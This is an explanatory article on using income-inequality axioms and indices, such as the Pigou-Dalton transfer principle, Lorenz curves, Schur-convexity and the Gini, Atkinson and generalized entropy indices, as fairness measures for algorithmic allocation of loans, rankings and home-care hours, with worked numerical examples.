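# Income-inequality axioms as fairness criteria for automated allocation decisions

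## How a way of measuring income inequality came to be applied to algorithms

Economists who study income inequality use axioms, which are short conditions a formula must satisfy before they accept it as a measure of inequality. Under the central axiom, the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, inequality falls when some income moves from a richer person to a poorer one without reversing their ranks. Since 2018, machine learning researchers have proposed applying the same axioms to any algorithm that gives people different amounts of something, such as credit, visibility, care or a score. This extends a theory developed for money to things that are often quite unlike it.

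Economists had to decide how to tell which of two income distributions is more unequal. Suppose two towns each have four people and a total income of 100. In Ashby the incomes are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and in Brook they are 16, 16, 16 and 52. The poorest person in Ashby has only 10, while nobody in Brook has less than 16, but one person in Brook has more than half of the town's income. The usual statistics also give conflicting answers. The ratio of the highest income to the lowest is greater in Ashby (4 against 3.25), while the standard deviation is greater in Brook (about 15.6 against 11.2). More arithmetic can't settle which town is more unequal, because the answer depends on which part of the distribution ought to count most.

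### From an algorithm to a list of benefits

Applying a measure of income inequality to an algorithm requires replacing each person's income with a benefit, a number for how well that person does under the algorithm. The list of everyone's benefits is the benefit vector. The economists' formulas can then be computed from this vector, whatever its numbers represent.

If a bank's program approves five of ten loan applications, and an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the benefit vector consists of five ones and five zeros.

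Suppose a shopping site ranks three sellers, and out of every 100 views the top place gets 60, the middle place 30 and the bottom place 10. The benefit vector for this ranking is (60, 30, 10). If the site swaps the top and bottom sellers every other day, the average vector becomes (35, 30, 35), which has the same total and much less spread.

Hours of home care need no conversion, since the algorithm's output is already an amount. In January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services merged two programmes for elderly and disabled people under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, and then began to set each person's hours of attendant care with a tool called Resource Utilization Groups, which works from a standard assessment. Nurses had previously decided the hours, the Associated Press (2018) reported when a judge ordered the state to stop using the formula.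 The formula covered about 8,000 people, and thousands of them received less care as a result. The judge ruled on a narrow point, the lack of adequate public notice. In a similar dispute, Nebraska's new assessment system cuts home care for many people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, according to *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services*, an account by the National Health Law Program, one of the organisations behind the lawsuit.

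### Inequality, welfare and group fairness

In the Arkansas case, people lost hours, and the formula may also have spread the remaining hours more evenly or less evenly than the nurses had. An inequality index measures only the spread. It turns a benefit vector into one number, which is zero when all benefits are equal. A social welfare function ranks benefit vectors as better or worse overall, so it also depends on the total. Suppose two people receive 10 and 40 hours, and a new formula gives each of them 10. Any inequality index drops to zero, even though welfare falls under any welfare function that treats more hours as better.

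Inequality indices and welfare functions are nevertheless closely related, and an index can be built from a welfare function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* credits the method to the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm. The first step is to find the equal amount per person that would be exactly as good as the unequal division. Suppose two people receive 10 and 40 hours. If welfare is the sum of the logarithms of the hours, then 20 hours each is equally good, because 20 × 20 = 10 × 40. An equal division would therefore achieve the same welfare with 40 hours instead of 50. The inequality index is the share of hours saved, which is one fifth, or 0.2. Multiplying the average, 25 hours, by one minus the index gives back the equal amount, 20. The index depends on the choice of welfare function, and one with a stronger aversion to inequality than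 the logarithm would yield a lower equal amount and a higher index from the same hours.

A group fairness metric compares averages between social groups, such as men and women. Two of these metrics come up constantly:

- Demographic parity holds when the same share of each group receives the favourable decision.
- Equal error rates hold when wrongful refusals are equally frequent among the deserving members of each group, and wrongful approvals equally frequent among the undeserving.

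Group averages can match while individuals fare very differently. If two women receive 10 and 40 hours and two men receive 10 and 40, both groups average 25, yet the inequality index above is still 0.2. The index can also be equal when group averages differ. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) describes ten people in three groups and two classifiers, C₁ and C₂, which are programs that approve or refuse each person. Both approve five people. C₁ approves half of every group, while C₂ approves half of one group, a quarter of another and three quarters of the last, so only C₁ satisfies demographic parity. But with approvals scored as 1 and refusals as 0, both benefit vectors contain five 1s and five 0s in different orders, so an index that ignores who receives which amount has the same value for both.

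### From Pigou to a computer network

The argument for transfers is older than the axiom. Hugh Dalton's *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (1920) refers readers to *Wealth and Welfare* (1912), by the Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou. Pigou's later book, *The Economics of Welfare*, argues that moving a pound from a rich man to a poor man raises total satisfaction because the poor man uses it to satisfy a stronger want. This holds only if the two men are "of similar temperament" and the transfer does not shrink the national income. Pigou also considered the objection that a rich man's upbringing lets him get more out of a thousand pounds than a poor man could. He granted that people often spend a sudden windfall foolishly, but argued that if the higher income lasts, they or their children acquire the tastes and abilities to use it, so in the long run the transfer itself removes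 the difference.

Dalton turned this into a problem of measurement. He argued that unequal incomes are objectionable because a more equal division would have produced more welfare, just as a farmer objects to very uneven rain because it reduces the crop. He therefore rejected the view that an economist measures unequal incomes as a biologist measures unequal heights. He assumed that people's welfare adds up, that income produces welfare in the same way for everyone, and that each further pound produces less. He then defined inequality as the welfare attainable if the same total income were divided equally, divided by the welfare actually attained. With two incomes of 10 and 1,000, and welfare equal to the logarithm of income, that ratio is about 1.35.

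Dalton tried using a logarithm to relate income to welfare, but found that it credited large incomes with too much welfare. He tried another formula, then admitted that nobody knew precisely how income produces welfare. So he turned to general principles that a measure should respect whatever the exact relation might be, the first of which was the principle of transfers. One popular statistic, the average distance of incomes from the mean, fails this test. It does not change if a government taxes people just above the mean to buy extra comforts for millionaires, provided the tax leaves none of those taxed below the mean. The standard deviation passes the test. Dalton acknowledged that the principle can rank only some pairs of distributions, and only when total income and the number of people are the same in both.

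Half a century later the British economist Anthony Atkinson made this approach the basis of the field. Brandolini, Jenkins and Micklewright (2018), in *Anthony Barnes Atkinson*, single out three results of his 1970 paper. He showed that every inequality index rests on a value judgement, which one can write as a social welfare function. He also showed that one can tell when all the standard indices will agree by comparing Lorenz curves, which plot the share of total income held by the poorest part of the population. Finally, he introduced a family of indices with an explicit parameter for how much the user dislikes inequality. Where two Lorenz curves cross, however, as those of Ashby and Brook do, the transfer principle does not determine which distribution is more unequal. LIS's *Inequality and economics* (2017), an essay on Atkinson from the cross-country income data centre, concedes that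 one may then have to commit to a single welfare function.

Computer engineers met the problem on their own. In 1984 a group at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, was studying networks in which many users compete for the same line. Much of the earlier work, they complained, only sorted schemes into fair and unfair, and the numerical measures that did exist had awkward properties. For users who receive amounts x₁ to xₙ they proposed the formula that engineers now call Jain's fairness index:

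(x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²))

The index equals 1 when everyone receives the same amount, as when 20 dollars is split among 100 people at 20 cents each. If ten of them receive 2 dollars each and the others nothing, it is 0.1, which is also the fraction of people who received anything. The formula was new to networking but close to existing work in economics. It equals 1/(1 + CV²), where CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Dalton had examined the coefficient of variation under another name and approved of it.

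The engineers deliberately left open which amounts the index should be computed from, and their own example shows that this choice can change the result for the same network. Each user has a window, a limit on how many packets of data may be under way at once. In their simplified model, every user waits equally long for a response, so an index computed from response times is 1. But the volume of data each user gets through grows in proportion to the window, so if the largest window is three times the smallest, an index computed from volumes can fall to 0.75.

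### Which of two unfair algorithms is worse?

Machine learning researchers came to inequality indices through a different problem, which was how to compare unfair algorithms. They had defined fairness conditions, including demographic parity and equal error rates, that could establish whether an algorithm was fair. Speicher and colleagues objected that these conditions gave no principled way to say which of two unfair algorithms was worse. Designers usually have to choose among algorithms that each violate some condition because, as several studies had found, an algorithm cannot in general satisfy all of them together. Designers also give up some fairness for accuracy, and to know how much they are giving up, they need a measure that is comparable across different kinds of model.

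The two classifiers C₁ and C₂ illustrate the difficulty. Of the ten people, five deserve approval (in the loan case, these could be the people who would repay) and five do not. The error rates are as follows.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁: deserving people refused | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| C₁: undeserving people approved | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| C₂: deserving people refused | 100% | 100% | 33% |
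| C₂: undeserving people approved | 100% | 33% | 100% |

Neither program has equal error rates. An obvious way to measure how unfair each one is would be to take the widest gap in error rates between any two groups. For wrongful approvals, that gap is 67 percentage points under both programs. For wrongful refusals, it is 100 points under C₁ and 67 under C₂, so C₁ appears less fair. But C₁ makes four mistakes and C₂ makes six, and C₂ has the narrower gap partly because it refuses every deserving person in two groups instead of one.

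Speicher and colleagues proposed assigning each person a benefit score based on both the decision and what the person deserved, then applying an inequality index to the scores. By this measure, C₁ scores 0.2 and C₂ scores 0.3, so C₂ is more unfair. Their index is half the square of the coefficient of variation, so Jain's index would have ranked the two programs the same way. Economics contributed a reason for choosing the formula more than the formula itself. Unlike a gap between groups, which is one ad hoc measure among many, an inequality index comes with axioms that people can inspect and accept or reject. They thought the approach would also extend to rankings, given a suitable definition of benefit, but left that for later work.

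But the axioms were developed for income. Cowell's *Inequality Measurement* describes the field as principally concerned with comparing distributions of personal income, and the case for transfers relied on facts about income. Money can pass from one person to another in any amount, the recipient can gain exactly what the giver loses, and an extra pound means less to someone who already has many. Pigou and Dalton also assumed that people benefit equally from the same income. Where that assumption fails, the argument weakens even for income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that equal incomes may no longer be a valuable goal if some people need more than others.

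Whether the axioms suit an algorithm's output depends on which features of income make them plausible and whether the output shares those features. Views on a shopping site are fairly similar to money because the site can shift them between sellers a few at a time, though it is hard to say how much less the thousandth view is worth to a seller than the first. Hours of care can also be moved between people, but an hour has a different value for a person who cannot get out of bed alone than for one who wants help with the shopping. A loan approval cannot be divided, and if a bank moves one from an applicant who would repay to one who would not, the second applicant may end up with a debt and little or no benefit.

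## The transfer principle, Lorenz curves and Schur-convexity

Dalton stated the transfer principle in words. To test an index against it, or to build it into an algorithm, a designer needs a form that allows calculation. Take a benefit vector x and an inequality index I. Pick two people, one with less than the other, and move an amount δ from the better-off person to the worse-off one, where δ is more than zero and at most half the gap between them. Call the new vector x′. The principle requires

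I(x′) < I(x)

for every such pair of people and every such amount. Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025), in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity*, set this strict form beside a weak one, I(x′) ≤ I(x), under which inequality may stay the same but must not rise.

A small case from Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) separates the two forms. Four people have 1, 2, 5 and 6 units, and one unit moves from the person with 5 to the person with 2, which leaves 1, 3, 4 and 6. An index that meets the strict form must fall. The range, which is the highest benefit minus the lowest, is 5 both before and after, so it meets only the weak form. (Aymeric and Magdalou use the case to question the principle itself, and economists have proposed alternatives that would not count this transfer as equalizing.)

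Even the weak form excludes some popular statistics, such as the 90–10 ratio, which is the income at the 90th percentile divided by the income at the 10th. Cowell uses this ratio to illustrate the growth of US inequality. If the person at the 10th percentile gives money to someone poorer, the denominator shrinks and the ratio rises. An index that equals zero for every vector, however, satisfies the weak form, and Yaish and colleagues count this as a reason to prefer the strict form. A milder remedy is to require that the index be zero only when all benefits are equal, but the range also meets that requirement.

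### Who, how many and in what units

Anonymity, which economists also call symmetry, requires the index to stay the same when people trade places, so (5, 10) and (10, 5) are equally unequal. It excludes any measure that depends on who received what, including every group fairness metric. It also widens the transfer principle. Suppose 4 units move from a person with 6 to a person with 1, leaving them with 2 and 5. Their order is reversed, but the amounts are the same as if only 1 unit had moved. As *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) points out, under anonymity any transfer smaller than the whole gap counts as equalizing. Dalton had set much the same limit. He noted that a transfer of half the gap reduces inequality the most, and he ruled out only transfers larger than the gap.

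Replication invariance, or the population principle, requires an inequality measure to stay the same when everyone is copied the same number of times, so (5, 10) and (5, 10, 5, 10) get the same value. This allows comparisons between a platform with a thousand sellers and one with a million. The sum of squared deviations from the mean violates the principle because it is 12.5 for (5, 10) and 25 for (5, 10, 5, 10). Dividing the sum by the number of people gives the variance, which satisfies the principle.

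Scale invariance requires that multiplying every benefit by the same positive number leave the index unchanged. Hours of care are then just as unequal when recorded in minutes. The axiom excludes the variance and the standard deviation, which grow when all benefits are scaled up, and also Dalton's own measure. Dalton held that raising all incomes in proportion reduces inequality. In the logarithmic version of his measure, the value for incomes of 10 and 1,000 falls from about 1.35 to about 1.31 when both incomes double.

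The rival axiom is translation invariance, which requires that adding the same amount to every benefit leave the index unchanged. The variance satisfies it, but the coefficient of variation does not. No index can satisfy scale invariance, translation invariance and the strict transfer principle together. Suppose one did, and two people start with 10 and 40 hours. Doubling gives 20 and 80, and taking 10 from each gives 10 and 70; neither step changes the index. Transferring 15 hours from the second person to the first gives 25 and 55 and must lower the index. Taking 15 from each then brings back 10 and 40 without changing the index, so the index for 10 and 40 would have to be lower than itself.

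The axioms don't settle the choice between relative and absolute measures, so the designer must. Cowell finds scale invariance natural for converting currencies but less so for a society that grows richer, where a change in shares that looked equalizing when people were poor may not look so when they are prosperous. The same doubt arises in allocating hours of care. If an agency's budget doubles and two clients go from 10 and 40 hours to 20 and 80, the gap between them grows from 30 hours to 60, but a scale-invariant index stays the same, as it would under a change of units. Tsang and Shehadeh (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures*, report no consensus on whether to use relative or absolute measures. They build their framework on absolute measures expressed in the same units as the benefits, so a planner can add a penalty for inequality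 to a cost in those units.

### What a transfer does to the Lorenz curve

A Lorenz curve plots the share of the total held by the worst-off fraction p of people, as p goes from 0 to 1. If everyone has the same amount, the curve is a straight diagonal line. Otherwise, it bows below the diagonal.

For the four people with 1, 2, 5 and 6, the running totals are 1, 3, 8 and 14. After the transfer they are 1, 4, 8 and 14. The poorest half's share of the total rises from 3/14, about 21%, to 4/14, about 29%. The curve rises at that point and is unchanged at the others.

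Rank people from poorest to richest, and suppose a progressive transfer moves δ from the person in position k to a poorer person in position h without changing the order. The running total of income rises by δ at positions h to k − 1. It doesn't change before h, where it does not yet include the recipient, or from k onward, where the gain and the loss cancel. The transfer therefore never lowers the Lorenz curve, and the new distribution Lorenz-dominates the old one.

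The converse is less obvious but also true. Whenever one Lorenz curve lies above another, transfers can account for the difference. This result is part of the field's foundational theorem.

### The Hardy-Littlewood-Pólya theorem

The mathematicians G. H. Hardy, J. E. Littlewood and George Pólya proved the result as a piece of pure analysis. Let x and y be two benefit vectors with the same number of people and the same total. The following statements are equivalent:

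1. Someone can turn y into x by a sequence of progressive transfers, relabelling people where necessary.
2. The Lorenz curve of x lies nowhere below that of y.
3. The sum u(x₁) + … + u(xₙ) is at least as large as u(y₁) + … + u(yₙ) for every concave function u.

In a concave function, such as the logarithm or the square root, each additional unit of input adds no more to the output than the unit before. If u is the welfare a person gets from a benefit, statement 3 means that x gives at least as much total welfare as y for every concave u.

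Three short arguments prove that the statements are equivalent. Statement 1 implies statement 3 because a transfer takes δ from someone with more and gives it to someone with less, and when u is concave, the receiver's u rises by at least as much as the giver's falls. In the running example, the sum of logarithms rises from 4.09 to 4.28 and the sum of square roots from 7.10 to 7.18.

To show that statement 3 implies statement 2, consider the concave function u(b) = min(b, c), which counts a benefit only up to a cap c. Let c be the benefit of the best-off person among the h worst-off in y. The capped sum for y is then the total benefit of those h people plus c for each of the others. The capped sum for x is at most the total benefit of its own h worst-off people plus c for each of the others. By statement 3, the capped sum for x is at least as large as the one for y, so the h worst-off people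 in x have at least as much in total as the h worst-off in y. This holds for every h, which gives the Lorenz comparison.

Proving that 2 implies 1 requires constructing the transfers. *An introductory review of the resource theory approach to thermodynamics* (2018) does this by induction. It includes the proof because physicists use the same theorem to work out which states of a system can change into which. Each step uses one transfer to bring someone to exactly the level of the best-off person in the target, which leaves the same problem with one person fewer. For example, to get from 8, 8, 2 and 2 to 7, 5, 4 and 4, one of the people on 8 first gives 1 to a person on 2. This leaves 7, 8, 3 and 2, and the 7 is settled. The person still on 8 then gives 3 to the person on 3, which leaves the giver on 5 and the recipient on 6. The 5 is now settled, and anonymity permits the two to have changed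 places. Finally, the person on 6 gives 2 to the person on 2, and both have 4.

Aymeric and Magdalou add another equivalent condition, which follows from work by the economist Menahem Yaari. Instead of transforming each benefit, we weight it by the person's rank and add up the results. The weighted sum for x must be at least as large as the sum for y under every set of weights that never gives a worse-off person less weight than a better-off one.

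Economists adopted the theorem around 1970. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies*, credit Atkinson and Kolm with showing how Lorenz rankings of distributions of a fixed total correspond to rankings of social welfare. When the curves do not cross, it is enough to assume that the relation between income and welfare is concave and the same for everyone, without knowing its exact form, which Dalton lacked.

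### Majorization and Schur-convexity

Mathematicians and computer scientists usually compare running totals from the other end, starting with the best-off person. For two vectors with equal totals, x majorizes y if, for every k, the k best-off people in x hold at least as much as the k best-off in y. The more unequal vector therefore majorizes the more equal one, which is easy to get wrong because Lorenz dominance runs in the opposite direction.

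Majorization can also be defined through averaging, since x majorizes y exactly when y = Ax for some doubly stochastic matrix A, a table of non-negative weights in which every row and column adds up to 1. *Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal* (Banerjee, Deo-Campo Vuong and Kleinberg, 2026), a study of how to share out resources that arrive over time, lists this among the equivalent definitions. The shopping site that swaps its top and bottom sellers every other day applies such a matrix. Rotating sellers among the same places, on any schedule, cannot make average views more unequal than they were under the fixed ranking.

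A function g is Schur-convex if g(x) ≥ g(y) whenever x majorizes y. A Schur-concave function reverses the inequality, which suits a measure of welfare. By the theorem, x majorizes y exactly when progressive transfers and permutations can turn x into y, so an index is Schur-convex exactly when it satisfies anonymity and the weak transfer principle. Schur-convexity implies anonymity because two vectors that differ only in who gets what majorize each other, so g must give them the same value. The strict transfer principle requires strict Schur-convexity, meaning that g(x) > g(y) whenever x majorizes y and y is not a permutation of x.

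The restatement is useful because Schur-convexity is easy to check. Every symmetric convex function is Schur-convex. Smooth symmetric functions can also be tested with calculus. A tiny transfer δ from person j to person i changes g by about δ(∂g/∂xᵢ − ∂g/∂xⱼ), so for g to be Schur-convex, the derivative for the worse-off person must be no larger than the derivative for the better-off person. Banerjee and colleagues list the variance and the largest benefit as Schur-convex, and the smallest benefit, the geometric mean and the capped sum as Schur-concave.

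But much of the literature on optimization states the axiom only in this weak sense. Tsang and Shehadeh identify Schur-convexity with the Pigou-Dalton condition, and the range is among the eight common measures they show satisfy it. If an algorithm minimizes the range of benefits among a thousand people, its treatment of the 998 in between doesn't affect the objective unless it changes the highest or lowest benefit. The total of all benefits, which ignores distribution altogether, is both Schur-convex and Schur-concave.

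In *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a planner who protects buildings against earthquakes, and they define one allocation as more equitable than another when the second majorizes the first. Giving three buildings survival chances of (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) is then more equitable than (1, 1, 0), but it also makes the total loss less certain. Exactly one building collapses under (1, 1, 0), while the number under the equal allocation depends on how the three failures are linked, which the planner may not know.

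### The standard indices

Write μ for the average benefit. Three families of index account for most applications.

- The Gini index is G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ). It is the average gap between two people, divided by twice the average benefit, and it equals twice the area between the Lorenz curve and the diagonal.
- The Atkinson index is A(ε) = 1 − [(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / μ, where ε > 0 expresses aversion to inequality. At ε = 1 the geometric mean replaces the first term of the fraction. This is Kolm's construction again, and for 10 and 40 hours it gives 0.2 at ε = 1.
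- The generalized entropy index is GE(α) = Σᵢ [(xᵢ/μ)^α − 1] / (nα(α − 1)). At α = 0 it becomes (1/n) Σᵢ ln(μ/xᵢ), and at α = 1 it becomes (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ/μ) ln(xᵢ/μ), the Theil index. At α = 2 it is half the squared coefficient of variation, which Speicher and colleagues used for their classifiers.

All three satisfy anonymity, replication invariance, scale invariance and the strict transfer principle as long as every benefit is positive. Generalized entropy indices can also be split into inequality within groups and inequality between groups, a property that *A strong factor for the reduction of inequality* lists among the family's axioms.

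Some software computes the Gini with n(n − 1) in place of n², which breaks replication invariance. That version gives 0.33 for (5, 10) and 0.22 for (5, 10, 5, 10), while the formula above gives 0.17 for both. Zeros, which are common when an algorithm refuses people, are a problem for the indices most averse to inequality. If one person has nothing, the Atkinson index with ε of 1 or more is 1 whatever the others have, so transfers among them don't change it, and generalized entropy with α of 0 or less has no finite value.

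The indices also differ in how much they change after a transfer. The change in the Gini depends on rank: moving δ from the person at position k to a poorer person at position h lowers it by 2δ(k − h)/(n²μ), provided the ranking stays the same. In the running example the reduction is 0.036, which takes the index from 0.321 to 0.286. For GE(2), the effect of moving a given amount depends only on the gap between the two incomes, so moving one unit from a person on 5 to a person on 2 lowers it by the same amount as moving one unit from a person on 15 to a person on 12 in the same population. GE(0) and the Atkinson indices fall more when the transfer is between the poorer pair.

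A recent proposal shows how much can depend on the strict form. Hippeläinen (2026), in *Measuring inequality and social stratification with Lorenz curvature*, builds an index from how sharply the Lorenz curve bends, since a sharp bend marks a gap between neighbouring classes. A parameter, stratification aversion, determines how much the sharpest bends count. When it is zero, everything inside the curve cancels and only the two ends remain. With M for the highest benefit and m for the lowest, the index is

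(M/μ)/√(1 + (M/μ)²) − (m/μ)/√(1 + (m/μ)²)

For the four people in the running example, the curvature index is 0.589 both before and after the transfer, so it meets the transfer principle only weakly. Among twelve countries with income data, Sweden is the second most equal by the Gini, the Atkinson index with ε = 0.5 and the Theil index, but seventh by the curvature index, because that index depends only on the extreme ends of the distribution.

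Even the weak form of the transfer principle can fail whenever stratification aversion is above zero, because a transfer may narrow one gap while sharpening another. Hippeläinen constructs a distribution that Lorenz-dominates another but has a near-kink in the middle. Once the parameter passes about 0.87, the index ranks the dominating distribution as more unequal. He accepts this as a trade-off for detecting class boundaries.

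| Index | Transfer principle | Scale invariance | Translation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | strict | yes | no |
| Atkinson, positive benefits | strict | yes | no |
| Generalized entropy, positive benefits | strict | yes | no |
| Variance | strict | no | yes |
| Range | weak | no | yes |
| Lorenz curvature, zero aversion | weak | yes | no |
| Lorenz curvature, positive aversion | can fail | yes | no |

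### Different totals and different numbers of people

The theorem covers only vectors with the same total and the same number of people. Replication and scale invariance extend it to vectors that differ in either. Any two vectors can be given the same number of people by copying each enough times, and then the same total by rescaling both to an average of 1. Neither step changes the Lorenz curve or the value of an index that meets the two axioms, so the theorem's conclusion also holds for the original vectors.

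An index is Lorenz compatible if it never gives a higher value to the Lorenz-dominant distribution, the one with the higher curve. Any index that meets anonymity, replication invariance, scale invariance and the weak transfer principle is Lorenz compatible. If it also meets the strict transfer principle, it gives the dominant distribution a strictly lower value.

Lorenz compatibility concerns shares, but a person who has to live on a benefit also cares about the amount. The generalized Lorenz curve keeps the amounts. Its height at a given fraction of the population, counted from the smallest benefit up, is the total benefit that fraction receives divided by the size of the whole population, so the curve ends at the average benefit instead of at 1. If one distribution's generalized curve lies nowhere below another's, its average welfare is at least as high under every welfare function that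 is concave and never falls as benefits rise. The requirement that welfare never falls is the only new assumption. *A new look at the Hardy-Littlewood-Pólya inequality of majorization* (Niculescu, 2021) credits the underlying extension of the theorem to Tomić and Weyl, who found it independently.

The ordinary and generalized Lorenz curves can rank two distributions in opposite orders. Cowell gives average US household incomes by fifths of the population for 1974 and 2004, in constant dollars. The poorest fifth's average rose from $9,324 to $10,264, and the richest fifth's from $95,576 to $151,593. Every fifth gained, so the generalized curve for 2004 is higher throughout. But the poorest fifth's share of total income fell from 4.3% to 3.4%, and the share of the bottom four fifths fell from 56% to 50%, so the ordinary Lorenz curve for 2004 is lower throughout. Every index that is Lorenz compatible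 and meets the strict transfer principle is therefore higher for 2004 than for 1974, and every welfare function of the kind just described is at least as high.

Levelling down can raise the ordinary Lorenz curve while lowering the generalized one. If a new formula cuts one client's care from 40 hours to 10 and leaves another's at 10, the ordinary curve rises to the diagonal, but the generalized curve falls from heights of 5 and 25 to heights of 5 and 10. If the formula instead gave the clients 15 and 20 hours, the generalized curve would have heights of 7.5 and 17.5. It would be higher than the original curve at the first point and lower at the second, so neither allocation would dominate the other.

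### When the curves cross

Lorenz curves can cross even when the totals are equal. The vectors (1, 5, 5, 9) and (2, 2, 8, 8) both total 20. The poorest person holds 5% of the total in the first and 10% in the second. The poorest half holds 30% in the first and 20% in the second, and the poorest three quarters hold 55% and 60%. The curves cross twice, so no sequence of progressive transfers turns either vector into the other.

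By the theorem, reasonable welfare functions must then disagree, and the capped sums make it easy to find two that do. If the numbers are daily hours of care and nobody gains anything from hours beyond the second, (2, 2, 8, 8) is better by 8 useful hours to 7. If hours are useful up to the fifth, (1, 5, 5, 9) is better by 16 to 14. The standard indices disagree as well:

| Index | (1, 5, 5, 9) | (2, 2, 8, 8) |
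|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| GE(2) | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| GE(1), the Theil index | 0.184 | 0.193 |
| GE(0) | 0.255 | 0.223 |
| Atkinson, ε = 0.5 | 0.103 | 0.100 |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Lorenz curvature, zero aversion | 0.68 | 0.48 |

None of these indices violates an axiom. GE(0) and the Atkinson indices in the table are strongly sensitive to the person with only 1 unit, while GE(2) is more sensitive to the gap between the two people with 2 units and the two with 8. In the Gini, these two effects happen to balance exactly.

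With two people, the more equal of two vectors with the same total is the one with the smaller gap between its entries, and every measure in Tsang and Shehadeh's class is a multiple of that gap. But majorization is a partial order, and with three or more people it always leaves some pairs of vectors unranked, as Bisi, Cunden and colleagues (2026) note in *Extreme value statistics for majorisation partial orders*.

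A partial order can still guide a choice between more than two options. Bisi and colleagues show that any two vectors with the same total have a unique closest common improvement. This allocation is at least as equal as both, and any other allocation that is at least as equal as both is also at least as equal as this one. Its Lorenz curve is the higher of the two original curves at each point. For the pair above, the running totals become 2, 6, 12 and 20, which gives (2, 4, 6, 8). This allocation is no more unequal than either original on every Lorenz-compatible index, and its Gini is 0.25. An algorithm that can reach (2, 4, 6, 8) does not have to rank the original two.

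One might try to add an axiom to compare distributions whose Lorenz curves cross. Atkinson (2008), in *More on the measurement of inequality*, written in 1973, asked which of these distributions can still be compared using a condition called third-order stochastic dominance. In effect, the condition also requires that a transfer across a given gap count for at least as much among poorer people as among richer ones. This settles some crossings but not the one above, where GE(0) and GE(2) still disagree although both meet the requirement. GE(2) only just meets it, because it counts such transfers equally at all income levels.

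Stronger axioms can force a complete ranking. *A Proof for Generalized Egalitarianism* (2026) starts from weak Lorenz dominance and adds conditions on how a ranking must treat two kinds of mixtures of Lorenz curves. One kind averages the curves' heights, and the other averages the curves after swapping the axes. Only the ranking by area, which is the Gini ranking, satisfies all these conditions. But someone who thinks (2, 2, 8, 8) is clearly better, because nobody has to manage on 1, will see the tie under the Gini index as a reason to reject one of the added conditions.

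Whoever picks an index therefore makes a value choice that the basic axioms leave open. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains that once Lorenz curves cross, the choice of index implies a view of how much loss is tolerable in a transfer from a richer to a poorer person. In the Atkinson family, the parameter ε represents that view. The ranking of (1, 5, 5, 9) and (2, 2, 8, 8) reverses at an ε of about one third, so a care agency that sets ε at 0.25 will prefer the first distribution, and one that sets it at 0.5 will prefer the second.

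## What counts as a person's benefit

Some programs only approve or refuse people, rather than setting an amount such as hours of care, so someone has to decide how much each kind of decision is worth to the person who gets it. In 2018, Speicher and colleagues proposed doing this by comparing each decision with the one the person deserved, and several software toolkits and a lot of later research use their method.

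Write 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The prediction is the program's decision, and the true label is the decision the person deserved. Then

benefit = prediction − true label + 1

A person's benefit is the decision they get minus the decision they deserve, plus 1, where approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. Everyone who gets the decision they deserve has a benefit of 1. A deserving applicant whom the program refuses has a benefit of 0, and an undeserving applicant whom it approves has a benefit of 2. The formula adds 1 because the generalized entropy index does not work for negative values.

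For the ten people and two classifiers described earlier, the equation gives these benefits:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| True label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Benefit under C₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Benefit under C₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

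Both rows average 1, so GE(2) is the sum of the squared benefits, minus 10, divided by 20. The squares add up to 14 for C₁ and 16 for C₂, which gives 0.2 and 0.3. (One diagram in the paper shows C₁'s benefits with the sign reversed, so that a wrongful refusal counts as 2. The index is still 0.2, but the group that gained appears to have lost.)

These values are exactly half the error rates, since C₁ is wrong about 40% of people and C₂ about 60%. To see why, let e be the share of wrong decisions, and let d be the share of people approved minus the share who deserve approval. The average benefit is 1 + d. Every wrong decision puts someone one unit away from 1, so the variance is e − d². GE(2) is the variance divided by twice the squared average:

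GE(2) = (e − d²) / (2(1 + d)²)

When a program approves as many people as deserve it, d is zero and the index is half the error rate. More generally, if two programs approve the same number of people from the same population, the index ranks them by accuracy alone.

### Other benefit tables

Speicher and colleagues also showed that other benefit tables reproduce the familiar group fairness metrics. In the table below, a dash marks people excluded from the calculation.

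| What the metric compares between groups | Deserving, approved | Undeserving, refused | Undeserving, approved | Deserving, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate (demographic parity) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrongful refusals among the deserving | 1 | – | – | 0 |
| Wrongful approvals among the undeserving | – | 1 | 0 | – |
| Mistakes among approvals | 1 | – | 0 | – |
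| Mistakes among refusals | – | 1 | – | 0 |
| None: the individual measure above | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the first six rows, a group's average benefit is either the rate that the metric compares or one minus that rate. If each person's benefit is replaced with their group's average, the index is therefore zero exactly when the program satisfies the metric, and otherwise measures how far the program is from satisfying it.

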